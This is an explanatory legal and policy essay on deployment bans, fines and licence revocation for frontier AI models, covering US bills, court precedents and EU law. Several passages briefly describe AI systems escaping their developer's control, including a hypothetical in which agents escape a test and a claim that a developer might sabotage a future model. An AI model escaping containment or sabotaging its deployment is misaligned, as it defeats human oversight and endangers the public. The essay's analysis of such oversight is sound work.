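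Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a developer used them internally and again before it released them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in the research. Hashim and colleagues argue that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such an order would apply to work that customers never see, so the government would depend heavily on its evaluators inside the company to check that the developer complied.

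The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes between the two. Large developers would normally have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, and outside evaluators would have to examine these risks at the largest companies. Anthropic's framework similarly asks for reports on internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, though the bans it lists concern deployment. Whether the AI Kill Switch Act applies to internal use would depend partly on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

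The Hawley–Blumenthal bill expressly counts publishing an open-source system as deployment. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does the same by covering making a model available to others for copying or modification. Both could therefore apply to a release of weights before it happened. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban would also apply to a Chinese developer such as Moonshot if it published a model for use in the United States, but the government would struggle to collect the penalty.

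The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to be able to stop its model from running and cut off its users. A developer can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, and it is unclear whether the duty covers them. If it does, publishing the weights of a covered model would put the developer in permanent breach, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. If it doesn't, the law would leave out the models that are hardest to stop. Congress could clarify which it intends.

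### The case for a blocking power

Safety groups argue that companies have shown they can't be trusted to set their own limits. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked for mandatory government-written standards and mandatory independent audits, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts. The letter supports enforceable rules in general, which a legislature could enforce with fines alone. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI have specifically endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models.

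The size of the harm is the best reason to add a ban to the fines. A fine imposed after a disaster has killed 50 people comes too late to help them, and a larger fine would do little more to deter a developer that already expects such a disaster to bankrupt it. A ban can prevent the harm if the regulator recognises the danger in time.

Supporters can also point out that the government has already blocked models without a law written for the purpose, as it did in June 2026. A statute could require officials to give reasons and let a judge review them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides neither reasons nor judicial review for the companies it bans, though its automatic rule leaves officials less room for favouritism. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, and Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

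### Regulatory capture and other objections

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would provide for outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of this idea in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large AI developer can afford lawyers, evaluators and security staff that a start-up can't, and its engineers are likely to help write the tests. A blocking power makes capture more valuable, because a company that persuades the regulator to delay a rival's model by two months can win the rival's customers during that time.

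Most proposals reduce this risk by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessments would apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Sacks' objection is stronger against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has no revenue threshold, so a new company that trained one very large model would have the same duties as Google.

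These thresholds don't prevent the opposite kind of capture, in which a regulator becomes too lenient towards the companies it supervises. A handful of developers would employ most of the people qualified to assess a frontier model, and an evaluator who hoped to work for one of them might hesitate to recommend a ban. Anthropic's framework suggests waiting periods before evaluators can join a developer, public ratings of their work, and random assignment of the best-rated evaluators. These measures are worth having even if Anthropic proposed them partly for its own benefit.

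Libertarians object to requiring approval for new technology, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has generally favoured dealing with specific harms instead. Officials who approve a dangerous model face a scandal, whereas hardly anyone notices if they delay a useful one, so they have a reason to be too cautious. This is a serious objection to the MONITOR Act, under which every advanced model would wait for approval. It applies much less to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would delay no releases and let the government act only after a serious incident. The drawback is that the government may have to wait until a model has killed ten people or escaped its developer's control.

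Another dispute is whether federal law should replace the state laws. The Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden them. The SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills would leave stronger state laws in place, as ARI and the other groups wanted. Anthropic's framework would allow limited federal override only if the federal rules are at least as strong as its strongest proposals.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, warns that Congress could override state laws immediately, while the tests and qualified assessors meant to replace them would take years to develop. The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its requirements for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress combined that timetable with an immediate override of state law, a developer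 that ignored its own safety framework in the first year would face neither California's $1 million fine nor the new federal standards.

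## What courts require of a ban, a fine and a revocation

A developer would probably challenge a ban on its model in court, whichever law the government used. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on an order withdrawing an AI model from the public, but courts have reviewed many other orders to stop a product or an activity. In 2010 a federal judge blocked a ban on deepwater drilling because the government had stopped work on all rigs after studying an accident on one.

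### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted almost three months. President Obama gave the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to report on what new precautions offshore drilling needed. The day after the report came out, Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His department applied the order to water deeper than 500 feet, halting work on 33 wells and freezing permits for others.

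Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued on 7 June, and Judge Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, blocked the ban 15 days later. Federal law allowed the department to suspend drilling that threatened serious harm. Feldman's objection was that the department's evidence did not support so broad a suspension:

- The report dealt with BP's accident and did not analyse the danger at the 33 other wells. Most of those rigs had passed an inspection after the explosion.
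- The report described drilling as riskier below 1,000 feet, but the ban began at 500.
- The department had apparently not considered a narrower order, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules.
- The report's summary said that seven experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them had never agreed to a blanket ban, which officials added after the review.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer for an environmental group that supported the ban, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, he says it would be reasonable to ground every 747 after one crashed. Who is right depends on what the aircraft, or the rigs, have in common. The FAA grounded every 737 MAX because they all had the same software, but it did not ground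 every airliner.

The rigs had different owners and designs, but the government had some evidence of a shared weakness. In one study, the blades meant to cut the pipe and seal a well in an emergency failed on three of the six rigs tested. In a follow-up, 7.5% of 214 cuts failed. Feldman could not see how this supported a ban starting at 500 feet, but another judge might have given it more weight. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) criticises him for ignoring the emergency and Congress's clear wish that the department suspend dangerous drilling.

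Hornbeck's victory had little practical effect. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and six days later one of his officials told the industry at a meeting to expect it. A lawyer who was there took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting work. Salazar issued the second ban on 12 July. Judge Southwick (2013) wrote in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* that it was the same "in scope and substance" as the first but had a fuller explanation and more evidence. Salazar lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks early.

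No higher court decided whether Feldman was right. Two of the three Fifth Circuit judges in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010) dismissed the government's appeal because Salazar had already withdrawn the first ban. Feldman later found the department in contempt and ordered it to pay about $530,000 in legal costs. The appeals court reversed the contempt finding because Feldman's injunction had prohibited only the first ban.

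A government that banned a whole class of AI models after one accident would face similar objections. Suppose one developer's agents escaped from a test, and officials responded by suspending every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Other developers would argue that the officials had investigated only one company's test, that no evidence showed the danger starts at 10²⁶, and that each model could be allowed back once it passed a containment test. The officials' best answer would be evidence of a shared fault, such as tests in which several developers' models escaped in the same way. If they had that evidence but had explained it badly, they could reissue the ban with better reasons, as Salazar did.

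### Reasons that match the evidence

Feldman took his test from the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *State Farm*. NHTSA had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, largely because it expected carmakers to install belts that owners would detach. The Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, an agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence led to its decision. A court can overturn the decision if the agency considered factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached an implausible result. The court may not substitute its own policy, and the agency's lawyers may not supply better reasons afterwards. An agency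 banning a model would therefore have to explain reasonably how its evidence supports a ban of that breadth, but it would not have to prove that the model will cause a disaster.

Judges usually defer most to an agency when it makes scientific predictions in its own field, which would help a regulator worried about a harm that has never happened. They are likely to defer less if the agency's own specialists disagree with it, as the Commerce Department's testers apparently did about Fable 5's safeguards.

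The nearest test of these rules for an AI developer is Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The label restricted government and military work with Anthropic, but the public could still use its models. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that the label was unlawful. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote one business day after the Defense Secretary publicly ordered the designation. The official warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models running on the Pentagon's systems, the government argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future model. The same official had also told Anthropic, the day after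 the designation became final, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a new contract. Lin concluded that the stated reason was a pretext.

Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second Pentagon designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. The Pentagon had used a different statute for this designation. AEI's *Of free speech claims and supply chain risks* gives that difference as part of the reason the two courts had already disagreed in the spring. A developer challenging a ban on national-security grounds could therefore win or lose on much the same facts, depending on the statute and the court.

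### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process. This normally means telling the person affected and letting them respond before the government acts. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

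- how much the person stood to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much more procedure would help;
- the government's interests, including the cost and delay of more procedure.

Eldridge lost, mainly because written medical evidence was fairly reliable and he could have a full hearing later.

In urgent cases the government can act before a court hearing. *Ewing v. Mytinger and Casselberry* (1950) was about Nutrilite, a food supplement that the FDA had seized in 11 separate actions because it thought the accompanying booklet misled buyers. Nobody claimed that the supplement was harmful. The Supreme Court still allowed the seizures because the company could contest them in court afterwards, though it acknowledged that they might do lasting damage to the business in the meantime.

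But the later hearing has to come soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court agreed that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because he might serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. The 18-day ban on Fable 5 raises the same problem. A court might well accept that officials had to act that evening but still object if the developer had no formal way to contest the order before it ended.

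In the Pentagon case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no emergency. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it, so it had time to send Anthropic its concerns. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about remote access in a single letter. The court relied partly on an August 2026 appeals ruling about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The government must give the company notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply unless it can show a particular need for speed, which it cannot do merely by mentioning national security.

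Lin gave one example of a genuine emergency that could matter a great deal for AI. The government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group could otherwise move it. A developer that learned of a coming ban could publish its model's weights or copy them to another country, so a regulator with evidence that this might happen would have a strong reason to act without notice. This argument would be weak against a developer that had always kept its weights secret and had obvious commercial reasons to keep doing so.

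The Administrative Procedure Act gives licence holders some extra protection. Before revoking a licence, an agency must describe the problem in writing and give the holder a chance to fix it. The agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A developer that had accidentally missed a test could normally save its licence by running the test.

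### Court orders to block or enforce a ban

A developer would usually ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the ban until the court decides the case. The leading decision is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court said the party asking for an injunction must show that it will probably win, that it will probably, not just possibly, suffer irreparable harm without one, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The Navy won because its need for realistic training outweighed the possible injury to the whales.

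Lost sales don't normally count as irreparable harm, because the losing side can pay for them later. But companies can rarely recover such losses from the federal government, so many judges count them. Feldman counted Hornbeck's lost contracts, and Lin accepted Anthropic's estimate that the Pentagon's measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. But serious losses don't guarantee an injunction. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Washington court agreed in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but refused to suspend the designation.

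A ban may end before even a fast court can rule on it. Lin issued her first injunction on 26 March 2026, 27 days after the Defense Secretary's order. At that pace, a ruling on the Fable 5 ban would have come nine days after the ban ended. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two, but few would want to put a possibly dangerous model back online after reading only the first few documents.

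The same test can also make it harder for the government to obtain a ban. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court said that an agency seeking a preliminary injunction must meet the usual four conditions unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. This matters for Anthropic's draft bill, under which a judge would decide whether to block a model. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 3%, the expected damage might be enormous, but irreparable harm would not be "likely" in the ordinary sense. Congress would need to tell judges to weigh the size of the harm against its probability, as courts do informally in some cases.

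### Free speech

The First Amendment limits bans on publishing information, and since the 1990s programmers have argued that it protects software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code (the version of a program that people write and read) was speech. The court struck down the licensing rule because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court supervising them. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* never became a binding precedent.

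*Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, had a more lasting result. In it, another appeals court agreed that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes a computer do things, so the government can regulate it more freely than a newspaper article. A restriction on code must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

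EFF, a digital-rights group involved in the encryption cases, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as those cases. The comparison is strongest for the code that a developer's engineers write. Model weights are harder to classify, since nobody writes them and people can't read them like source code. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In a 2025 lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's answers were speech. Users could also claim a right to receive information, whoever its author is.

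If models do count as speech, a release block may be a prior restraint, meaning an order that stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts are especially hostile to these. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) it allowed states to review films before their release, but only if the censor acted quickly and had to go to court to ban one. A law requiring approval for every new model would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it included similar deadlines and court review. The government's best precedent is a 1979 order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. That order did not last, because the government dropped the case once others had published similar information.

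The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of 17 January 2025 is more favourable to the government. The justices unanimously upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to the American market. They assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Because the law concerned a foreign adversary's control of the app and not the views on it, they used a test much like the one in *Junger*. They found that preventing China from collecting sensitive data on Americans was an important enough interest to justify the law, and that the government did not have to prove it had chosen the mildest remedy. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

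Courts would probably apply the same lenient test to a ban based on a model's ability to write working cyberattacks, since the concern is what the code does. They would apply a much stricter test to a ban on a model for giving politically biased answers. The government's motive also matters. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids even when an agency is otherwise free to choose another supplier.

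### Challenging an export-control order

Export controls appeal to a government that wants to avoid these arguments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts that let a court overturn an arbitrary decision. So a company that received a letter like Anthropic's could not bring the kind of case that Hornbeck won, even if the government's evidence were just as weak.

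A challenger could still claim that the order violated the Constitution, or that Commerce had completely exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The second claim rarely succeeds when Congress has ruled out ordinary review. In 2025, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out a possible argument for such a claim. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. Commerce said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and Fable 5's users saw its answers but never its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules exempt object code, the machine-readable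 form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct part of the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of copying a model from its answers shouldn't make those answers a controlled release either. The argument is good, but it may not show that Commerce went completely beyond its powers.

Legion Legaltech, a customer, made arguments of this kind in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June 2026. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to block. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government instead of suing. Cooperating was probably the faster way to get its models back, since Anthropic had limited grounds for a challenge and was losing sales every day.

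### Why a fine can be harder to impose than a ban

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury trial, because the Seventh Amendment preserves juries for the sort of case that English courts of law heard in the eighteenth century. Those courts awarded money, while separate courts of equity, which had no juries, issued orders to do or stop doing something. A civil penalty punishes a wrongdoer by demanding money, so it requires a jury, while an order to stop does not.

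The U.S. Supreme Court then explained in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) how an agency can still begin the penalty process itself. The Federal Communications Commission had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The Court allowed this by eight votes to one because neither company had to pay until the government won before a jury. Unpaid penalties earn no interest, and the commission may not hold an unpaid order against a company in other proceedings. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, could take its penalties from a person's wages.

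A company that receives one of these orders can therefore choose not to pay and wait to see whether the government sues within the five years it has to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026) reports that some experts expect more companies to do this. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could copy the arrangement in new laws, although agencies would then depend more on the Justice Department to bring their cases.

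The right to a jury depends on the historical type of remedy, not on its severity. If Congress gave a regulator the power to impose both bans and fines, the regulator could order an AI model offline immediately and defend the order before a judge afterwards. To collect a $1 million fine for the same breach, it might have to persuade a jury years later. Many people would consider the ban harsher, since it could cost the developer hundreds of times as much.

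The jury requirement also weakens bans, because the government would probably need a verdict before collecting the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day from a developer that defied an order. An injunction backed by contempt fines would therefore be faster. No jury is required in some areas that Congress may leave entirely to agencies, including immigration and foreign commerce, and the government could argue that export-control fines fall within this exception. Courts have often treated the grant and withdrawal of licences as falling within it too, so revoking a developer's licence probably wouldn't require a jury.

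### European law and the Artegodan case

EU courts test a ban for proportionality. The ban must be capable of achieving its aim, there must be no milder measure that would be equally effective, and the burden must not be excessive compared with the benefit. Feldman's complaint that officials had ignored narrower options would fall under the second requirement. If the Commission withdrew a model for giving dangerous medical advice, the developer would argue that requiring it to block medical questions would have been enough.

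Under the AI Act, the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement give developers of general-purpose models the right to be heard before the Commission acts. The Commission must state its exact reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible.

A developer has two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a decision. Meanwhile, the decision stays in force unless the court's president suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer must show a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the president then weighs the interests on both sides. Lost income seldom counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, so a start-up with one model would have a better chance of getting a suspension than Google would.

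*Artegodan v Commission* (2002) is the closest European counterpart to *Hornbeck*. In March 2000 the Commission ordered EU countries to withdraw approval for several appetite suppressants, including one sold by Artegodan, a German company. The Commission's scientific advisers had reviewed the same group of drugs in 1996 and found that the benefits outweighed the risks. By 2000 they had no important new data on safety or effectiveness, only a stricter standard under which a slimming drug had to work in the long term.

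The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, annulled the withdrawal in November 2002. It held that the Commission had no power to make the decision and that, even if it had, a change of standard could not justify the withdrawal without new evidence. The court put health before economic interests and accepted that an authority may withdraw a drug when solid evidence raises reasonable doubts about it, even if scientists have not settled the matter, but it said the authority must produce that evidence. On appeal, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 on the question of powers alone.

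The lesson for AI is limited, because the Commission does not approve models under the AI Act, so withdrawing one would not contradict an earlier approval. It could still matter if the AI Office examined a model, accepted the developer's safeguards and later demanded a withdrawal on the same evidence. The office would have a stronger case if it could cite a new jailbreak, a serious incident or a better test.

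The court's president suspended the order for Artegodan for a time, and the company eventually won its case, but it got no compensation when it later sued the Commission for its losses. The EU pays compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the person harmed, and in 2012 the Court of Justice confirmed that Artegodan had not shown one. Fines are easier to correct because, under the AI Act, the court can cancel, reduce or increase them, whereas it can only uphold a withdrawal or annul all or part of it.

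### The three sanctions compared

| | Deployment ban | Fine | Licence revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure before | US: notice and a chance to reply, except in an emergency. EU: normally ten working days to reply | US: the chance of a jury trial before the company must pay. EU: preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply | US: written notice and a chance to comply, with exceptions for wilful breaches and public safety. EU: no AI licence to revoke |
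| Speed | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Usually years | Usually months or years, though a suspension can be immediate |
| Evidence needed | Enough to justify the ban's scope; often no proof of a breach | Proof of a breach | Usually proof of a breach, or that the holder no longer qualifies |
| Review | Judges check the reasons and procedure, but barely at all for US export controls | US: a jury considers the facts afresh. EU: the court can change the amount | Judges check the reasons and procedure |
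| If the order was wrong | The ban ends, but lost sales are rarely recoverable | The company gets its money back or never pays | The licence returns, but lost sales are rarely recoverable |

Some of these rules are well settled. American agencies must normally explain their decisions, and they can act before a hearing in a real emergency. The right to a jury is settled for penalties like the one in Jarkesy, but courts are still working out which other penalties it covers. In the EU, proportionality and the right to be heard apply to every decision the Commission takes against a developer.

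How these requirements apply to AI models is mostly untested. No court has decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech, whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, or how strong the evidence must be for a withdrawal under Article 93. It is also unclear what a judge would do if an agency's best evidence were classified or too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for making a pathogen. The judge could read it privately, but the developer might then have to respond to evidence it couldn't see.

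A developer that wins in court may not get its model back online immediately. When an agency has made only a procedural mistake, American courts sometimes leave its order in place while the agency corrects the mistake, as the appeals court did with Hesai's listing. A regulator that had good evidence but wrongly skipped the notice could keep a model offline while it heard the developer's side. Judge Lin, by contrast, threw out the Pentagon's designation completely because she found it unlawful in substance as well as procedure.
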